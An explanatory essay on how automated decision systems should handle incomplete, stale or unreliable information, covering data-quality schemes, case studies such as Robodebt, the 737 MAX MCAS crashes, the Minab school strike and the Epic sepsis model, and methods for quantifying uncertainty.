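# Designing intelligent systems to act safely and explain their decisions on medium- or low-quality information

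## What makes information poor, and why it is hard to act on

Hospitals, banks, carmakers and armies use intelligent systems to make decisions or advise the people who make them, often before good information is available. A program that monitors hospital patients for signs of collapse must decide whether to raise an alarm based on whatever results are on file, and an automated car in fog must brake or drive on. If someone later asks why the system acted as it did, bad data is a weak excuse, because the designers knew the data would often be bad. They therefore need to design the system to choose actions that are safe given what it does not know, and to give reasons that another person can check. Poor information makes both harder, because it makes wrong actions more likely and provides less evidence to justify the system's choice.

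Most current systems of this sort contain a trained model, a program that a computer has tuned on many past cases until its outputs match what happened in them reasonably well. The model's output for a new case is called a prediction, even when it is about the present, as in "this patient has sepsis". Many models also give the probability that the prediction is true, as a number from 0 to 1. If a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.3 on many days, it should rain on about three in ten of them.

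*Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) uses "explanation" and "trust" in roughly their everyday senses. An explanation is information about why a system produced a particular output, which is different from a justification of the decision. Trust is the extent to which a person believes that the outputs are correct or useful for the task, and a person can have too much or too little of it. The paper deals with military coalitions, where the problem of acting on poor information is severe. Commanders have to make decisions even though staff have no time to clean and label incoming data, the situation changes during the operation, opponents may plant false data, and the network is unreliable.

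### Quality depends on the use

Information quality is how well information suits the decision someone uses it to make. Information suits a decision when it is as complete, accurate, current, consistent and reliably sourced as the decision requires.

In *Beyond accuracy*, Wang and Strong (1996) took the idea of fitness for use from research on manufactured products and applied it to data by asking the people who use data what they care about. A first survey of 25 people in industry and 112 business students with work experience produced 179 attributes. In a second, 355 business-school alumni rated the importance of 118 of them. Statistical grouping and a card-sorting exercise then reduced the list to fifteen dimensions. Accuracy was the most important single attribute, but the dimensions also included believability, timeliness and relevance. Whether a record is complete depends on its purpose,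 and most of the people sorting the cards treated completeness this way. The researchers had filed it under accuracy, as a property of the data alone, but only four of the eighteen sorters agreed, while twelve put it with relevance to the task.

The survey covers what American business people said mattered to them, which may not be what harms decisions most. But the central point does not depend on the sample, and a military case in the same paper illustrates it. Naval researchers began building an image system after the 1991 Gulf War showed that one was needed. A pilot or planner using it first states the task, such as planning a strike or assessing damage, and then how recent and sharp the pictures must be. A clear, accurate photograph of a bridge from the day before a raid may be good for planning the raid, but it is useless for finding out whether the raid destroyed the bridge.

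### How information goes wrong

Missing values are the most familiar defect, and why values are missing can matter more than how many are missing. *Investigating the missing data mechanism in quality of life outcomes* gives two examples, a questionnaire lost in the post and one that a severely ill patient felt too weak to fill in. The loss in the post has nothing to do with the patient's health, but the second questionnaire is missing because of the poor health it would have recorded.

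Statisticians classify missing data with a scheme that Rubin introduced in 1976, whose category names are notoriously confusing. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random*, explain the categories using blood pressure in routine health records. If the patients without a reading are a random subset of all patients, the values are "missing completely at random". In practice, doctors measure older patients and heart patients more often, so the unrecorded pressures tend to be lower than the recorded ones. If age and heart disease fully account for that difference, so that recorded and unrecorded pressures are alike within any group of similar patients, the values are "missing at random". Imputation, or filling in missing values with estimates, can then be unbiased, because the recorded patients in each group represent the unrecorded ones.

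A doctor is more likely to record the weight of a patient who looks overweight than that of another patient whose records are otherwise the same. The unrecorded weights are then "missing not at random", because whether a weight is recorded depends on the weight itself, and standard imputation will overestimate them. No test on the records can distinguish this from data missing at random, where missingness depends only on recorded values, because the test would need the unrecorded weights. Deciding which case applies requires knowledge of how the clinic works.

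A gap in the data can also be informative. Doctors order tests when they suspect something, and they test sicker patients more often, so the pattern of gaps may carry clinical meaning, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* notes. A missing test result may mean that an experienced doctor saw no cause for worry, or that the ward was busy.

Noise is error that scatters readings around the true value. A blood-pressure cuff that shows 128 and then 136 on the same resting patient is noisy, and repeated readings help because the errors partly cancel. Stale information was correct when it was recorded but is now out of date. In *Evaluation of a Sepsis Alert System at a Veterans Affairs Medical Center*, Roberts, Akbar and colleagues (2024) tested an automatic alert and had to exclude alerts triggered by laboratory samples more than 48 hours old, although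 the laboratory may have measured those samples accurately.

Unrepresentative data describe the wrong population. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, give the example of a lung cancer model built on data from Americans, which may misjudge the risk for someone exposed to Delhi's polluted air. Selecting only the most complete hospital records to improve data quality can also make a sample unrepresentative, because sicker patients tend to have fuller records. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues found in *Hidden in plain sight* (2014) that, among 10,000 patients who had anaesthetics, those in a severe health class had about five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthiest.

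Contradictory records give different answers to the same question, sometimes only because they are poorly labelled. Wang and Strong describe an investment firm whose managers believed their data to be perfectly accurate. Users pointed out that figures from different servers had no stated currency or unit, so nobody could be sure whether a number meant dollars or yen, thousands or millions. Two correct entries for the same sum could therefore appear to conflict. Information can also be doubtful because its source is unreliable, as with a tip from an informant whose earlier tips mostly proved false. For that reason, British police ask everyone who submits an intelligence report to rate the source, according to the College of Policing's *Intelligence report*.

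Tampering is harder to defend against than noise because someone has chosen the error for its effect. Averaging does not help if an adversary has pushed every reading in the same direction. Saeed and Omlin cite findings that an image-recognition model can mislabel a picture after a change too small for people to notice.

An out-of-distribution input is one unlike those the system was trained on. Such an input may be complete, accurate and fresh, which makes the defect easy to miss. COVID-19 brought hospitals many patients whose disease did not exist when developers built the widely used Epic Sepsis Model. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and total daily alerts rose by 43% although the hospitals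 held 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off after its nurses complained. The study did not measure how many of the alerts were correct. Hospitals had also cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which could explain the higher share of patients with alerts but less easily the rise in total alerts.

### Defects in the training data and defects in the case at hand

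A defect can be in the data the model learned from or in the decision-time input, which is the information the system receives about the present case when it must decide. The lung cancer model has the first problem, though the Delhi patient's own record may be flawless. The stale laboratory samples are an example of the second.

Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance*, tested the effects of poor training data and poor decision-time input separately. They damaged tabular datasets by controlled amounts and measured how well fifteen standard algorithms performed. They damaged only the training data in one set of runs, only the test data in another, and both in a third. The test data represent decision-time input.

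Gaps in the training data alone did surprisingly little harm to algorithms that sort cases into classes, except that one algorithm's performance collapsed on one dataset once more than half the values were missing. Gaps in the test data alone reduced performance faster, and eventually the models did worse than a rule that always guesses the most common class. Gaps in both did less damage than gaps in the test data alone, and this was also true for algorithms that predict a number.

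The likely cause is that the experimenters marked each missing value with a number outside the normal range, such as −1 for an age. A model trained on data that includes −1 can learn to discount it, but a model trained without it processes −1 as a real age. A developer who trains a system only on complete records may therefore find that it handles incomplete ones badly.

Training data still matter, although most of the classifiers tolerated wrong labels on up to a fifth of the training cases with a loss of no more than 10% on the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives it finds. This tolerance has a limit. *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) found that poorer training data impaired classifiers and made some fail completely. The experiments by Budach and colleagues used fairly simple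 models and artificial damage, with missing values placed completely at random. Values in real records are often missing for a reason, so the size of these effects will not transfer directly to a hospital.

Developers have time to inspect training data and compare them with known outcomes. The input a system receives when it must make a decision is a harder problem, because nobody knows the outcome yet and there may be no time to ask for more information. That input is the main subject here.

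### What "medium" and "low" quality could mean

The simplest grade is a percentage. Budach and colleagues define the completeness of a table with *f* input columns and *n* rows as

Completeness = 1 − (1/*f*) × Σ missing(*cᵢ*)/*n*

where missing(*cᵢ*) is the number of gaps in column *i*. A table with three input columns and four rows has twelve cells, and two gaps give it a completeness of 5/6. A system can compute this on the spot. But the formula counts every gap alike, so a patient's record scores the same whether it lacks a postcode or a list of drug allergies. Their score for accuracy has a worse limitation for present purposes: it measures the distance between recorded and true values, and at decision time nobody has the true values. Software can count gaps and read dates. Accuracy and reliability have to be judged from other evidence, and two professions have long-standing schemes for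 doing so.

Intelligence services use the Admiralty code, which gives each report a letter that rates its source and a number that rates its content. The wording below condenses STANAG 2511, a 2003 NATO agreement that Dragos reproduced for a research working group.

| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
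| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Cannot be judged | 6 | Cannot be judged |

The rater must choose the letter and the number independently, and any combination is possible. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2, while a report from the same source that nobody can assess gets B6. Rating them separately guards against the common mistake of believing a report because one likes the source. The code also distinguishes a lack of information from a bad rating. F means that nobody has used the source before, so a program that converted the letters into scores from six down to one would rank a new source below a proven liar.

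The numbers depend heavily on whether a report agrees with what is already on file. A report that conflicts with a target's established pattern of behaviour gets a 4 or a 5. The first true report of a change in that behaviour would therefore get a poor rating, even though that is when the rating matters most.

Medical reviewers grade bodies of research with a scheme called GRADE, which more than 100 organisations have adopted, including the World Health Organization. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) sets out the procedure. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty and evidence from observational studies normally at "low". Reviewers then lower the grade, usually by one level for each serious problem, for any of five reasons: bias in how researchers ran the studies, unexplained disagreement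 between results, evidence about a somewhat different question, imprecise estimates, and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. A few features, such as a very large effect, can raise the grade. The lowest level is "very low". Cochrane's *Assessing the certainty of evidence* (2021) defines "moderate" certainty as meaning that the true effect is probably close to the estimate but may be substantially different.

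Reviewers grade each outcome separately, so one small group of studies can supply evidence of different grades. In a review of compression stockings on long flights, reviewers gave a high grade to the evidence that stockings prevent symptomless blood clots in deep veins. They gave a moderate grade to the evidence on clots in surface veins, because the plausible range of effects included no benefit. They gave a low grade to the evidence on swelling, because the researchers had used an unvalidated measure and the people scoring it knew who had worn stockings.

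The grade can also change with the decision, even when the data stay the same. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) discusses trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, which found 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 52 fewer to 6 fewer. If patients consider 5 fewer deaths per 1,000 enough to matter, the whole range exceeds that threshold and the grade is unchanged. If the threshold is 10, part of the range falls below it, and reviewers lower the grade for imprecision. The grade then affects how strongly a panel can recommend a treatment, because *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) generally reserves strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty.

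The same reasoning defines "medium" and "low" quality for a single decision. Information is of medium quality if one action is still best despite its known defects, but somewhat worse defects would reverse the choice. It is of low quality if opposite actions could each be best, depending on defects that nobody can rule out. The grade depends on the decision as well as the information, so a system must identify the decision before grading it.

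### The triage example

An invented case will make the calculations concrete. All its figures are made up.

A patient arrives at a hospital where a system advises staff on who needs urgent treatment. The patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One in ten similar patients has it. A blood test is positive in 80% of patients with sepsis and in 10% of patients without it. This patient's test is positive, but the sample is twelve hours old.

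*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports less favourable figures from 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. At the chosen alarm threshold, the model caught 62% of the stays with sepsis and correctly raised no alert in 87.6% of the others, but it gave about six false alerts for every true one. Nearly three quarters of the sepsis cases occurred within the first twelve hours in hospital, so in the triage example the patient's condition may have changed completely in the twelve hours since the sample. The old result is probably good enough for deciding to repeat the test. Whether it is good enough for starting treatment or sending the patient home depends on how strong the evidence from a fresh positive result would be, and how much weaker it has become with age.

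## Decisions that went wrong because of bad information

Staff in the triage example can at least see how old the blood test is. In four real cases, the people or machines that acted either had no sign that their information was defective or had one and acted anyway. The information was an old record of a building in Iran, an estimate of people's income in Australia, a reading from a faulty sensor on an airliner, and a sepsis score that hospitals adopted based on results from elsewhere.

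### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

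The Pentagon began a full investigation of the Iran school strike in March. In October its report was still unpublished, and officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Most of what the public has heard about the findings therefore comes from anonymous officials, and the report may contradict some of it.

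The deadly strike on a school in Minab, Iran, resulted from a badly outdated entry in a US military database, which classified the site as a naval facility of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the Guard's base inside one compound, but images from 2016 show a fence between them and a separate school entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch.

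The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* reports that an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the targeting database, so the remark never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years without correcting its entry. Targeting officials were reportedly using imagery last updated seven years earlier. If so, even that imagery was taken after the fence was built.

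There were later chances to catch the error. Reviewers normally look over targets in the last day or two before a strike, and can ask for software to compare old and new images if something seems odd. However, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) points out that a reviewer who sees only one picture has little reason to think anything has changed. Central Command, which carried out the strike, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. An internet search might have caught the error, since the school appeared in Iranian business listings.

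Central Command prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that merges more than 150 kinds of data. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first day. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that some staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the work.

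CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account in July, summarised by Aydogan (2026). They said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts telling users to re-verify old information, but senior commanders set them aside to move quickly. Both accounts can be true if the alerts were in a different system from Maven or reached only some of the people involved. The difference matters for prevention because better software can add missing warnings, but if commanders overrode the warnings, there need to be limits on who may do so.

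An officer asked to justify the target that morning could have said that the official database listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility, but not that anyone had recently confirmed this. The entry was good enough evidence for ordering a new satellite picture but low-quality evidence for launching a missile, because nobody had ruled out that the site was now civilian. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence".

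### Robodebt

Officials running Australia's Robodebt scheme drew faulty inferences from mostly accurate figures. According to the 2023 *Report* of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, between 2015 and 2019 the department that paid welfare benefits compared people's yearly incomes in tax records with the incomes they had declared while claiming. A person's benefit depended on income in each fortnight, which the tax records did not contain. If the totals disagreed and the person did not supply payslips or bank statements, the system divided the yearly figure evenly across fortnights and treated the result as the person's actual income in each one.

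An invented case shows the error. Someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and correctly declares no income while claiming benefits for the other 13. The year's income is A$26,000, so the average is

A$26,000 / 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight.

The system now has A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income for every fortnight on benefits, or A$13,000 in all, and calculates a debt from it, even though every number it started with was correct. The average matches the true fortnightly figure only when income is steady, so it is least likely to match for people who move in and out of work, as many benefit claimants do.

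This was imputation, a sound method for estimating the average income of a large group when the statistician states how uncertain the result is. Robodebt instead used estimates to make claims against individuals and ignored the uncertainty.

Many people could see the problem. Staff had previously investigated mismatches by hand and could ask employers for pay records. Government lawyers advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the legislation. From 2017, Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. Recipients knew what they had earned, but some had to find payslips from years before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found in 2017 that the first letters omitted the number of the helpline set up for recipients.

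In November 2019, the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had raised against Deanna Amato was invalid. By the time the same court approved a settlement in 2021, the government had claimed about A$1.7 billion in invalid debts from some 433,000 people and had collected about A$750 million of that.

The department could truthfully have told a recipient that the tax office's income total for the year was higher than the total declared. That difference justified asking the recipient about it but not raising a debt, because it didn't show whether the person had earned the extra money while on benefits. The scheme treated silence as evidence and applied the averaged figure to anyone who did not answer, including people who had never received the letter.

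### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had added it to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

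In its 2019 final report, Indonesia's transport safety committee traced the Lion Air accident to a replacement sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. A repair shop had miscalibrated it, and mechanics had installed it the day before the crash. The crew of the next flight encountered the fault and survived by switching off the electric motor that moved the tail surface. In the maintenance log, they mentioned some of the warnings they had seen, but not that the control column had shaken throughout the flight to warn of a stall, or that they had needed to switch off the motor. Mechanics worked on the symptoms in the log, and the next morning another crew took off with the faulty sensor still in place.

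Soon after the Ethiopian flight took off, its left angle-of-attack sensor showed 74.5 degrees while the right one never exceeded 15.3, according to Ethiopia's 2019 preliminary report. An airliner climbing normally cannot have an angle of attack as high as the left sensor showed. Ethiopia's final report attributes the failure to an electrical fault, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thinks something, most likely a bird, struck the sensor. Either way, comparing the two readings would have exposed the fault.

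Boeing had meant every 737 MAX to alert the pilots when the sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, the alert worked only on aircraft whose owners had bought an optional display, and the Lion Air aircraft did not have that display. The Indonesian investigators noted that the alert would have helped mechanics as well as pilots by pointing to the sensor.

Boeing justified relying on a single sensor by assuming that pilots would recognise an unwanted nose-down movement and correct it within seconds. The Indonesian report found that assumption wrong, because a false reading also set off several other warnings at once, and the manuals did not describe MCAS. MCAS moved the tail each time because the sensor showed that the angle of attack was too high, which would have been a good reason if the reading had been true. That reason became less and less credible as the Lion Air captain pulled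 the nose back up more than twenty times, but MCAS was not programmed to treat his corrections as evidence that the sensor was wrong.

### The Epic sepsis model

Early in the pandemic, the University of Michigan switched off alerts from a sepsis model made by the software company Epic, which had already been performing poorly there. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked the model's scores for 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only about one in eight alerted patients had sepsis.

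The study also reported the area under the curve, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than one without. Random guessing would give 0.5. The Michigan team found 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documents.

Santoro (2026), in *When AI Fails, What Actually Failed?*, blames bad records for this, writing that the hospital's data were incomplete and inconsistently coded, with laboratory values and vital signs entered late or in fields the model could not read. The 2021 study instead attributes the gap between its result and Epic's to timing. The Michigan team counted only scores from before sepsis set in, and when they added scores from up to three hours afterwards, the area under the curve rose to 0.80. Incomplete records may also have made the model perform worse, but the study provides no evidence that they did.

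*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) further supports the timing explanation. The model's area under the ROC curve fell from 0.62 to 0.47 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture. This suggests that much of the model's apparent accuracy came from records of what doctors did once they suspected an infection. A model like that can look accurate in a company's test and still give almost no early warning.

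The bad information was therefore more in the evidence about the model than in the patient's chart. A hospital manager in 2018 could have justified using the model because its developer had found it accurate on other hospitals' patients. Reviewers using GRADE would lower the certainty of that evidence because it was indirect, as it concerned other patients and partly a different question. Any hospital with past records could have checked the model by running it silently and comparing its scores with what happened to the patients. The Michigan study did not measure how many patients the missed alerts harmed. Doctors promptly treated many of the patients the model missed, and it flagged only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, 7% of all patients with sepsis.

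*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists outside tests at other hospitals, where areas under the curve ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The original model used fixed weights, whereas the second version, released in November 2022, trains on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The newer version does better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found areas between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 stays in four US health systems. But results still differed a good deal between institutions and false alarms were common, so the study advises each hospital to run its own test.

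### Good evidence for a different question

In all four cases the information was reasonable evidence for something, but not for what the decision depended on.

| Case | What the information described | What the decision depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Minab | The site about a decade earlier | The site on 28 February 2026 |
| Robodebt | Income over a year | Income in each fortnight on benefits |
| 737 MAX | The reading of one sensor | The aircraft's true angle of attack |
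| Epic model | Accuracy elsewhere, probably including late scores | Early warning for this hospital's patients |

At Minab, the record was passed on without the existing doubt about it. The same thing happened on a small scale at Lion Air, where one crew had seen the control column shake but the next crew's paperwork did not include this. A system can prevent this by storing each doubt with the fact it concerns, so that nobody can retrieve one without the other. In the triage example, the system should pass "positive" and "twelve hours old" together to every later calculation.

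Robodebt lost a different label, the one showing that an income figure was an average. Once the average entered the debt calculation, it looked the same as a figure from a payslip. The remedy is provenance, a record of where and when a piece of information was obtained and how it has been changed since. A field marked "estimated from annual total" would have been very easy to add, and it would have made the weak basis for each debt obvious to any official or tribunal that looked at the file.

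MCAS had no second source, although another sensor was available on the other side of the nose. At Minab, several people reviewed the same building over the years, but if each began from the same database entry, they didn't count as separate sources, and their agreement added little evidence that the entry was correct. A new satellite picture or a business listing would have been independent of the entry and could have contradicted it.

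Hospitals assumed that the Epic model would be as accurate for them as it had been where Epic measured it. Boeing similarly assumed that airline crews in a cockpit full of alarms would respond as quickly as its safety analysis required.

More warnings would have solved only part of the problem. Much of the data on the war's opening targets was over ten years old, so re-verification alerts may have appeared on a large share of the list, giving analysts little help in deciding which records to check first. Checking every record is also slow. When US intelligence staff set out in 2017 to refresh several thousand old targets in North Korea, the critical ones alone took more than a year. A useful warning has to reflect what would happen if the record were wrong, so a fixed site in a town may deserve checking before a remote one whose record is just as old. In the months before the war, analysts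 reportedly gave priority to mobile and more threatening targets, which left places like the school until last.

### Were these failures of system design?

One objection is that people and institutions caused these disasters, and that better-designed systems would have made no difference. Former officials interviewed by Albergotti blamed Minab on the people who gathered the intelligence and built the target lists, and said AI might well have caught the mistake. Santoro argues that anyone consulting the same database would have reached the same conclusion, so the remedy is better intelligence work.

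Santoro was writing in June, before CNN reported the overridden alerts. If that report is right, the people responsible had a sign that the entry was unreliable, and another commander might have acted on it. That would make the human failure worse, but it would also raise a question about design, because people built a platform that let a target go forward with a re-verification alert still open. Kevin T. Baker makes a broader version of this point in an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), arguing that people chose to compress the steps between detecting a target and destroying it, which left ample room for error. Natali Gbele argues in Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) that such systems shape what people see before they decide, so the legal duty to verify a target should extend to checking the system. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that the strike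 "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake".

The two 737 MAX crashes come close to showing what happens when the people change and the system stays the same. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the US regulator told airlines how to respond to the fault. The Ethiopian crew used the switches that cut electric power to the trim, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel, and they lost control after restoring the power. US investigators also criticised the crew's handling of the flight, including its speed. But informing pilots better did not make the design safe, and regulators let the aircraft fly again only after Boeing had changed MCAS, the automatic trim software, to compare both sensors.

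The Epic model gives the objection more support. A hospital could have discovered the model's weaknesses with an ordinary local test, and skipping that test was a management decision.

Robodebt's automatic use of averaged income added to the harm, because staff with the same tax data had previously been able to ask for payslips. But lawyers had warned the government before the scheme began, and tribunals warned officials again in rulings while it was running. Labelling each average as an estimate would not have stopped officials who already knew the averages were estimates. It would have given recipients, and the tribunals they appealed to, written proof that the department had no evidence of recipients' earnings in any particular fortnight.

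## Measuring what the system does not know

A label such as "estimated" or "twelve hours old" shows staff that a piece of information is weak, but not how much less they should believe it. To show how much, the system has to quantify the weakness.

### The triage calculation

Of 1,000 patients like the one in the triage example, 100 have sepsis, and a fresh test is positive in 80 of them. It is also positive in 90 of the 900 who do not have sepsis. So 80 of the 170 patients with a positive test have sepsis:

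P(sepsis | positive) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

A fresh positive test therefore raises the probability of sepsis from 10% to 47%. But this patient's sample is twelve hours old. Suppose that a positive result of that age has an even chance of still being informative, in which case it is worth as much as a fresh one, and that otherwise it carries no information and leaves the patient at 10%. The probability is then the average of the two figures:

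0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 10% = 28.5%

The calculation assumed an even chance. If staff can say only that the chance is between 20% and 80%, the same calculation gives a range of 17% to 40%, and the answer should be reported as that range.

A hospital that had checked thousands of old samples and found half of them still informative would report 28.5%, as would a hospital that had checked none and took the middle of the range. A doctor who sees only "28.5%" cannot tell which hospital produced it. The difference matters if the threshold for starting treatment lies between 17% and 40%, because only the first hospital knows whether its patients are, on average, above or below the threshold.

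### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or ambiguity in the case itself, and more training data would not remove it. Even with a fresh result and unlimited past records, the system would give the patient 47%, because only some patients with a positive test have sepsis and nothing in the input separates them from the rest. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the system's lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. The range from 17% to 40% is epistemic, since the hospital could narrow it by studying how quickly its test results go out of date.

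Tomsett and colleagues illustrate the difference with a program that identifies enemy vehicles in pictures. Its aleatoric uncertainty should be high for a picture that resembles the training pictures but lacks the features that distinguish one vehicle from another. Its epistemic uncertainty should be high for a vehicle in a camouflage pattern that the enemy has just introduced.

*JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring something further about a case can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although many writers call it irreducible. If staff repeat the blood test, and the errors of the second test are unrelated to those of the first, a positive result raises the patient's probability from 28.5% to 76% and a negative one lowers it to 8%. No amount of extra training data would have done that. The usual distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty concerns whether more training cases would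 help. This is a serious limitation for a system with poor input at decision time, because staff at the bedside want to know whether to take another measurement.

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) treats the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty as a convention that depends on the chosen model and inputs. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that researchers use the two words for more than two ideas. Standard estimates of the two also appear to overlap. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) describes experiments in which estimates of aleatoric uncertainty detected out-of-distribution inputs about as well as estimates of epistemic uncertainty did, although this is supposedly an epistemic task.

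The overlap may be partly due to how models are designed. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) describes a model with a separate component for each kind of uncertainty. Its epistemic uncertainty tracked its errors, while its aleatoric uncertainty was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions.

### What calibration leaves out

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, defines it for a yes-or-no outcome *Y* and a model *h* as

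P(*Y* = 1 | *h*(*X*) = *p*) = *p* for every *p*

A model is calibrated if, of all the cases to which it gives probability *p*, a share *p* turn out to be true. To test this, developers usually sort predictions into bins by predicted probability, compare the average prediction in each bin with the observed frequency, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight.

A system can pass this test without using any information about the individual patient. If one in ten patients has sepsis, a system that gives every patient a 10% chance of having it, whatever their test results, is perfectly calibrated.

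Calibration can also hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a system predicts a 28.5% risk of sepsis for each of 200 patients, half with well-documented records and half with sparse ones. If 40 patients in the first group and 17 in the second have sepsis, the overall rate is exactly 28.5% and the measured calibration error is zero, even though the prediction is far too low for the first group and far too high for the second. Hoarau proposes a stricter standard, epistemic calibration, which requires predictions to match observed frequencies among cases with the same average prediction and the same reported spread around it. The system would fail this standard if it reported a wider spread for the patients with sparse records.

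Developers can often correct ordinary calibration errors with little effort. In temperature scaling, they divide the model's raw scores by a single number, chosen using cases held back from training, to make its probabilities less extreme. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, this works on data like the held-back cases but does not help the model detect unfamiliar ones, where it can still assign high probabilities to wrong answers.

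### Ensembles and Bayesian models

Training sets a neural network's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. Many other values of the weights would have fitted the training data about as well. If those values give different answers for a new case, the training data did not determine the answer, so their disagreement is a natural measure of epistemic uncertainty.

A Bayesian network starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, updates it with the training data, and averages the predictions of all settings in proportion to their probability. Exact calculation is feasible only for the simplest networks, so practical versions approximate it. A deep ensemble is a cruder method in which developers train several networks, commonly five, on the same data from different random starting points and average their outputs. Gillis and Trappenberg report that ensembles have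 consistently beaten approximate Bayesian networks in benchmarks, although the advantage shrinks once each network is properly calibrated. Ensembles probably do better because networks with different starting points reach quite different solutions, whereas the common approximations cover only the area around one solution. An ensemble of five networks requires five times the computing of a single network.

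Suppose five networks assess two patients. For the first patient, all five give a probability of 0.3. For the second they give 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.70, which also average 0.3. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome with average probability *p̄* splits into two parts:

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) + variance of the *pᵢ*

The first part estimates aleatoric uncertainty and the second estimates epistemic uncertainty. Both patients have a total of 0.21. The first patient's total is all aleatoric, while the second patient's is 0.151 aleatoric and 0.059 epistemic, so more knowledge might change the second patient's figure.

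Networks in an ensemble can agree because they share a mistake. In *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) trained an ensemble on artificial data in which the true curve oscillated rapidly in one region with almost no noise. Standard training discourages complicated curves, so the networks smoothed over the oscillations in much the same way. The ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low where its predictions were plainly wrong, and it treated the misfit as noise in the data.

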